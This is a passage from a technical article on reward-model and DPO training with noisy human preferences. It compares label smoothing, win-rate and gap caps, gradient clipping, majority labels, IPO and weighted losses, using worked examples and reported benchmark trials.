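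The lapse model doesn't follow the Borda order. An error in a predicted win rate counts for less when the prediction is near the 95% ceiling, so the A–C pair loses more influence than the B–A pair. With 10% random answers, A is only just ahead, and at 11% the fit puts B first. Reducing gaps and reducing reversals are separate goals, since the lapse model requires larger gaps than the ordinary fit but is the only one of the three that can restore this majority.

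Each of the three methods uses a single ε for all pairs. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that annotators are less consistent on close pairs than on clear ones, so a single ε is probably too high for near-unanimous pairs. The robust correction is also most sensitive to ε on those pairs.

Software settings add to the confusion. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a popular library for training language models, the `label_smoothing` setting gave conservative DPO by default and robust DPO if the user also chose the "robust" loss. The current page, *DPO Trainer*, describes the setting as a flip probability for robust DPO and as a separate parameter for a method called EXO. A report that a model used "label smoothing of 0.1" may therefore mean that training either shrank or stretched the win rates.

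### What trials have found

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on film reviews. They had GPT-2-large continue the openings of reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs that clearly differed in sentiment, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs. Smoothing the labels made DPO worse, but it improved the result when they trained a separate reward model and then ran PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The robust correction did best in both cases, with an average reward of 0.99 for DPO and 0.94 for PPO, out of a possible 1.

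A second test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose true noise rate is unknown. The researchers tried four values of ε with the robust method, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for label smoothing. This favours the robust method, since smoothing might have done better at another value.

Wang and colleagues make the strongest claim for smoothing, calling it "critical" for GRAM, their generative reward model. GRAM reads both responses together and predicts the letter of the better one. They first trained it to write pairs of responses without preference labels, then fine-tuned it on labelled pairs with ε = 0.1. In the 3-billion-parameter version, removing the smoothing lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 83.6% to 82.1%, so the gain was useful but modest for a step they call critical. Their smoothing moves probability only between the two possible answers.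 With what they call vanilla label smoothing, accuracy was 82.5%.

The best ε also depended on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on new pairs from the training source peaked at 71.9% near ε = 0.01, while accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 85.1% at ε = 0.1. Raising ε above 0.1 lowered accuracy on both tests.

| Trial | What it measured | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
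| Chowdhury and colleagues, reviews, DPO | Average sentiment reward | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Same, reward model and PPO | Average sentiment reward | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same, dialogue, GPT-2-large | Improvement in win rate over the starting model | 22.2% | 18.3% |
| Same, dialogue, Llama-2-7B | Improvement in win rate over the starting model | 45.8% | 39.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, GRAM, 3 billion parameters | Accuracy on RewardBench | 82.1% | 83.6% |
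| Same, ordinary generative model, 8 billion parameters | Accuracy on RewardBench | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Same model | Accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Same model, used to train a policy | Policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 | 6.8% | 8.8% |

The results for Wang and colleagues' generative models may not carry over to ordinary reward models. A generative model computes its preference from both responses at once and doesn't have to give each response a single reward. It could therefore prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so one of the constraints that produce reversals doesn't apply to it. The evidence for smoothing is less favourable in ordinary reward models. Xie and colleagues tried it on two base models, and it lowered average RewardBench accuracy for both.

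None of these trials counted reversals, since RewardBench doesn't record the size of majorities and the film-review experiment removed close pairs before training. A model could gain a point on either test while contradicting more 55% majorities, or the reverse. A developer could test this by running the audit described earlier on the same reward model trained at several values of ε. Capping only the extreme win rates would be a natural comparison, since it doesn't change the targets for contested pairs.

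## What capping win rates and reward gaps changes

Label smoothing leaves the twenty voters' reversal in place because it shrinks every margin by the same factor. A cap changes only the extreme values. Developers use the word "clipping" for several operations of this kind, and their effects differ:

- A *win-rate cap* replaces every win rate above c by c, and every one below 1 − c by 1 − c, before fitting.
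- A *gap cap* changes the loss so that a label earns no further credit once the chosen response leads by m.
- *Gradient clipping* limits how far the parameters move in one training step.

### Capping the win rates

Capping win rates at c = 0.85 lowers A's win rate over C from 95% to 85% and leaves the other two win rates unchanged. A's Borda score becomes 0.45 + 0.85 = 1.30, below B's 1.35, so B ranks first in the fit.

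| Change before fitting | A over C | B over C | B over A | Borda scores of A and B | Fitted rewards of A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 80% | 55% | 1.40, 1.35 | 1.99, 1.91 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 86% | 74% | 54% | 1.32, 1.28 | 1.42, 1.36 |
| Cap at 0.85 | 85% | 80% | 55% | 1.30, 1.35 | 1.51, 1.59 |
| Cap at 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 55% | 1.20, 1.30 | 1.03, 1.17 |

Smoothing at 0.1 and a cap at 0.85 lower A's win rate over C by almost the same amount. But smoothing also lowers B's win rate over C by six percentage points, which the cap does not change.

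Any cap c below 0.90 restores this majority. When c is between 0.80 and 0.90, A's score is 0.45 + c, which is less than B's unchanged score of 1.35. When c is below 0.80, A and B have the same capped win rate over C, so B's direct win over A decides the order.

With three free rewards and equal label counts, a cap can never create a reversal. Suppose the majorities rank X above Y and Y above Z. Y overtakes X only if Y's margin over Z exceeds the sum of twice X's margin over Y and X's margin over Z. If the cap lowers either of X's margins, that margin alone is still at least as large as Y's capped margin over Z, so Y can't overtake X. If the cap lowers neither, the sum stays the same and Y's margin over Z can't grow, so the cap can't put Y ahead.

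With four items, a cap can do harm. Suppose X beats Y with 51%, Z with 99% and W with 60%, while Y beats Z with 80% and W with 77%. X has the higher Borda score, 2.10 against 2.06, because of its near-unanimous win over Z. A cap at 0.85 lowers X's score by 0.14 and leaves Y's unchanged, so Y ranks first even though a majority prefers X to Y. Any cap between 0.62 and 0.95 has this effect.

Shared features also weaken the repair. In the three-question example, where the insomnia answers differ by ℓ units of warmth, a cap narrows the range of lengths at which the fit reverses the tax majority:

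| Cap | Lengths ℓ at which the fit reverses the tax majority |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.13 to 1.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 to 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| 0.75 | none |

The cap lowers the upper end of this range much further than heavy smoothing, which only brings it down to 1.16. But a developer who checked the cap only at ℓ = 1 would think 0.85 was low enough.

### A cap needs real win rates

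When each pair has only one label, capping win rates at 0.85 gives every chosen response a target of 85%. This is the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.15, so it fixes no more than smoothing does.

Small panels fall in between. Suppose each question in the three-question example represents a large group of similar pairs, five people vote on each pair, and we cap each panel's vote share at 0.85. The cap changes only the 5–0 votes, so the average target becomes 83.4% for insomnia, 75.1% for bread and 54.5% for tax. The fit still follows the tax majority, but the deciding difference in Borda scores is 0.007 instead of 0.05. With three-person panels, the reversal returns.

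It is better to cap the win rate of a whole group. If a group of similar pairs has win rate p above the cap, smoothing its labels with

ε = (p − c)/(2p − 1)

brings the group's average to c. For a 95% group and a cap of 0.85, ε is 0.11. Groups below the cap keep their original labels. The weak point is the grouping, since a group that mixes clear and contested pairs has a moderate average and escapes the cap.

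### Capping the reward gap

A cap on the reward gap works on single labels because it doesn't need win rates. The loss for one label becomes −ln σ(min(Δ, m)), where Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the other response's reward. Once Δ reaches m, the label contributes no gradient, but labels that favor the other response still push the gap down.

On the twenty votes, m = 1.5 leaves A and B tied, both 1.5 above C. The loss has a kink there, so we have to check the slope on each side. At a gap of 1.5 the model predicts 81.8%. Per label, moving one reward away from 1.5 changes the loss at these rates:

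| Move | Effect of the comparison with C | Effect of the A–B comparison | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A up | +0.041 | +0.050 | +0.091 |
| A down | +0.132 | −0.050 | +0.082 |
| B up | +0.164 | −0.050 | +0.114 |
| B down | −0.018 | +0.050 | +0.032 |

Any move away from the tie between A and B raises the loss, and the loss is convex, so the tie is the best fit. Raising B's reward lowers the loss on the comparisons with A at a rate of 0.05. But once B's gap over C exceeds 1.5, the sixteen votes for B over C no longer affect the gradient, and the four votes for C raise the loss at a rate of 0.164.

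A and B tie at every m up to 1.73, A leads between 1.73 and 1.99, and the cap has no effect above 1.99. No value of m puts B first. Likewise, for any reversal among three free rewards with equal counts, a gap cap can produce a tie but can't restore the majority's order. A reversal requires the dissent on the B–C pair to exceed twice B's margin over A, and that much dissent always holds B at the cap.

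Several recent methods for training a policy directly on preferences use a similar cap. *RePO* (2025) replaces the log loss with max(0, γ − Δ), where Δ measures how strongly the policy prefers the chosen response and γ is a target between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to Δ is the same size for every label below γ and zero above it. On the twenty votes, this loss also ties A and B, at γ. *SLIME* (2026) multiplies a loss of this form by a sigmoid, so the gradient fades between a soft margin and a hard one instead of dropping abruptly to zero.

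With shared features, the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues still applies under these caps. Their theorem on unanimity and pairwise majority consistency covers every convex loss that never rises as the chosen response's lead grows, provided the loss is lower at some lead than at a tie. The capped log loss and the hinge loss in *RePO* both meet these conditions.

That theorem need not apply to a nonconvex loss, such as the sigmoid loss, σ(−Δ). This loss stays between 0 and 1, which limits both the penalty for a wrong prediction and the credit for a right one. For a pair with win rate p, the average loss is p − (2p − 1)σ(Δ). Since σ(Δ) can't exceed 1, widening the gap for a near-unanimous pair can lower the loss only by a limited amount. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) uses a sum of such terms and proves that raising the score of a response that beats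 every other always lowers the loss.

The scores therefore need a ceiling, and several responses can tie at it. If we restrict the twenty voters' rewards to a range from 0 to R, B reaches the ceiling for any R, and A also reaches it when R is below about 3.5. With R = 6, B gets 6 and A gets about 4.2, and the resulting order agrees with every majority.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) recommends sigmoid and related losses for a different reason. Flipping a random share ε of the labels multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 − 2ε on every pair, which leaves the best fit under these losses unchanged. The drawback is that training can get stuck with badly wrong rankings. When the chosen response scores 4.60 below the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 0.99 under the log loss but only 0.01 under the sigmoid loss.

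### Clipping gradients

Gradient clipping usually adds up the gradients of all the pairs in a batch and, if the norm of the sum exceeds a threshold, scales the sum down. This multiplies every pair's gradient by the same number, so at zero weights the insomnia pair's gradient is nine times as large as the tax pair's both before and after clipping. If training uses all the data at each step, clipping can't move the best fit, because the gradients sum to zero there and scaling leaves that sum at zero.

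Clipping can have some effect when batches are small. If one batch contained only the insomnia pair and another only the tax pair, a threshold of 0.1 would cut the first pull from 0.45 to 0.1 and leave the second at 0.05. Real batches mix many pairs, which mostly removes this effect. Xie and colleagues, who found a small gain from clipping, say it aids stability but doesn't address how pairs are weighted relative to each other.

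Clipping each label's gradient separately changes the fit. A label's gradient is largest when the model gives that label a low probability, so clipping mainly weakens dissenting votes. With each gradient capped at ½, the twenty votes give A a reward of 2.55 and B 2.59. B ranks first because its comparison with C had more dissenting votes than A's did. Both gaps over C are wider than in the ordinary fit, so this clipping doesn't help a developer who wants smaller gaps.

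### Training on majority winners only

If the cap c is below every majority's win rate, all majorities get the same target, so only their direction matters. If each response's reward can also vary freely and every pair is compared equally often, the rewards rank the responses in Copeland order. Majority-label training produces the same order by replacing every win rate with 0% or 100%. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method also respects every unanimous preference when every annotator ranks every response. They say its main limitation is that it needs many more annotators and labels.

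Ge and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, training on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency with any loss that never rises as the correct lead grows. The argument is the same as the earlier one for single labels, where scaling up correct weights drives the loss towards its minimum.

That argument requires weights that can grow without limit. Ge and colleagues used six responses to show that unanimity can fail, where c′ is a near-copy of c and everyone prefers c′. Weights of (1, 3) match every majority, but the reward gap between c′ and c is only 0.005, and the weights must be 400 times as large for the gap to reach 2. With 10% label smoothing on the majority labels, the weights settle near (1.63, 0), and the model ranks c′ below c. A developer who smooths majority labels, or replaces them with win rates capped at a low value, therefore loses the guarantee. Penalizing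 large weights can have the same effect. So can stopping early, since in this example the model already ranks c′ below c after the first training step.

Ge and colleagues prove that when no weights match all the majority preferences, every rule for linear rewards that uses only majority labels can contradict a unanimous preference. Their example has nine responses described by four features. Eight have +1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the ninth, c*, has one fifth on all four. A majority prefers c* to each of the others, but no weights can rank it first. One of the other eight always has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, and the reward of c* is at most four fifths of that.

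So the rule has to place some other response x above c*. Each of the five voters ranks one response above c*, and at most two voters choose the same one. For every possible x, Ge and colleagues construct a group of five such voters who all prefer c* to x, and every group produces the same majorities. A rule that uses only majorities treats a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote the same, so it returns the same ranking for every group. Whichever x it places above c*, one group unanimously prefers c* to x.

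Their remedy is the place-by-place rule described earlier, which they call *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (Pareto optimality). It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. It also puts a majority's favourite first, and the response it ranks first stays there if a voter moves that response up in their own ranking. However, if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, combining the groups can produce a different one.

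The rule decides whether a response can take the next place by solving a linear program, which finds weights that satisfy a list of inequalities if any exist. With n responses, there may be about n²/2 inequalities, or 500,000 for a thousand responses. The rule also needs the majority direction on every pair, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating from samples. Many other weights would give the same ranking, so the sizes of the reward gaps mean little. This is a serious limitation if a developer uses the rewards to train a policy with a penalty, because the policy depends on those sizes.

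Xiao and colleagues also propose a target based on first-place votes instead of majorities. The target for X over Y is X's share of the first-place votes that the two receive. Among the twenty voters, 11 rank B first and 9 rank A first, so the target is 55% for B over A and 100% for either over C. These targets never conflict, and B gets a higher reward than A. But the method ignores rankings below first place, so a response that many people rank second can lose to one that it beats head to head.

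### A finite target for every label

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, deals with unlimited gaps by replacing the log loss with a squared error. Like DPO, it trains the policy directly. Let h be the log of the factor by which training has changed the policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. For each label, IPO minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²,

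where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model (the article calls it τ). Averaging over the labels on a single pair gives a best value of h = (p − ½)/β, which is linear in the win rate and finite even at 100%.

| Win rate | Factor on the policy's odds at β = 0.1, exact Bradley–Terry fit | The same, IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 6 trillion | 90 |
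| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

In a small experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on three responses, with one label for each pair and all labels consistent with a single ranking. DPO ended up always choosing the top response, however strong the penalty was. IPO stayed closer to the uniform starting policy when the penalty was strong. At β = 1, its exact solution gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

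However, IPO doesn't fix the twenty voters' reversal. When people compare every pair equally often, its best policy depends on each response's average win rate, so it follows the Borda order. Relative to the base model, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of e^(0.0167/β), or 1.18 at β = 0.1. Squared error is also strictly convex, so the impossibility theorem still applies with shared features.

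The article says that, in a case with four responses, DPO picks the first because it beats the second 99% of the time, while IPO picks the fourth, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. The objectives don't explain this difference, so it must come from the sampling or the optimisation. If every pair is compared equally often, the fourth response has a Borda score of 2.25 and the first only 1.49, so an exact DPO solution would also favour the fourth. Even averaging log-odds would put the fourth ahead.

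### Losses that widen strong preferences

Much of the work on reward losses instead tries to give strong preferences more influence. Xie and colleagues trace one version to Meta's Llama 2 (2023), whose developers subtracted a margin μ from the reward gap, making the loss −ln σ(Δ − μ). *APLOT* (2025) works out the effect on the gradient, which is large while the gap is below μ and gradually shrinks above it. The margin is a minimum to aim for, not a cap, because the gradient still has magnitude ½ when the gap reaches μ, and no finite gap minimizes the loss for a unanimous pair.

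If the votes on A and C have a margin of 1 and the other votes have no margin, A's lead over B in the twenty-voter fit grows from 0.08 to 0.25.

Another version multiplies the loss by a weight for preference strength, which has the same effect as adding labels to the strong pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme from the INF-ORM reward model, in which GPT-4o judges whether the chosen response is slightly better, better or much better. The pair then gets a weight of 1, 3 or 10. (The paper calls these weights "margins", although they multiply the loss and are not subtracted from the gap.) Giving the A–C, B–C and B–A pairs weights of 10, 3 and 1 would increase A's lead to 0.67.

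The benchmark evidence favours weights over margins. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from Nvidia, compared the ordinary loss, a margin loss and a weighted loss on the same data. The model trained with the weighted loss ranked 92.7% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary loss, and also beat the margin version. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised the score to 93.7%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the weighted loss again for reward models built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the comparisons by Xie and colleagues, margins lowered average accuracy for both base models, and weights gave no consistent improvement.

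These gains don't show that near-unanimous pairs should have more influence, because the weights measure how strongly annotators prefer a response, not how many prefer it. A spelling correction might win every vote and still get a weight of 1, while a contested answer about medication might get a weight of 3 from people on both sides. Such weights can offset the likelihood's emphasis on agreement. As with the smoothing trials, RewardBench scores can't reveal reversals.

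### Choosing an operation and its setting

| Fault | Operation to try | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lopsided pairs reverse contested majorities | Win-rate cap | Needs win rates for pairs or groups, and can create reversals |
| Gaps on unanimous pairs grow with training time | Gap cap, label smoothing or IPO | May leave the order unchanged or produce ties |
| Occasional batches cause very large steps | Gradient clipping on the whole batch | Doesn't change the balance within a batch |
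| The developer wants majorities to decide | Majority labels without smoothing | Ignores the size of majorities and can contradict unanimous preferences |
| Some preferences matter much more than others | Weights from measured strength | Can widen a reversal |

To choose c, a developer can fit the same model at several caps, such as 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and test each on held-out contested pairs using the audit described earlier. Most verdicts will be the same at every cap, so new votes are most useful on pairs whose verdict changes with the cap. A sensible choice is the highest cap at which lowering c further brings no clear gain on contested pairs. The developer should also check lopsided pairs, where agreement should hardly fall, and confirm the chosen cap on fresh prompts, because selecting the best of five settings on the same data makes it look better than it is.

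A gap cap can be chosen in the same way, but near-ties need a separate check. If many contested pairs have gaps very close to zero, their order depends on rounding and the random seed, so a modest gain in agreement may be luck. A starting value for the cap, m, can be based on the intended effect on the policy. A gap of m multiplies the policy's odds by e^(m/β), so m = 1.5 allows a factor of about 20 at β = 0.5. A pair's gap can still exceed m because other comparisons also affect it.

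With win rates capped at 0.85, the fit treats 99% agreement the same as 85%. In the earlier example about caution, this cap lowers the number of recipe pairs needed to outweigh the poison pair from about 25 to 18. The cap changes the policy more. Suppose the base model is a thousand times more likely to write the dangerous answer than the safe one that 99% prefer. At β = 0.5, an exact fit to the original win rate makes the safe answer more likely, as in the earlier policy example. With the cap, training multiplies the safe answer's odds by only 32, and the dangerous answer remains about 31 times as likely. A developer who caps win rates should therefore exempt prompts where near-unanimity reflects a serious risk, and apply the cap to matters such as tone and length.
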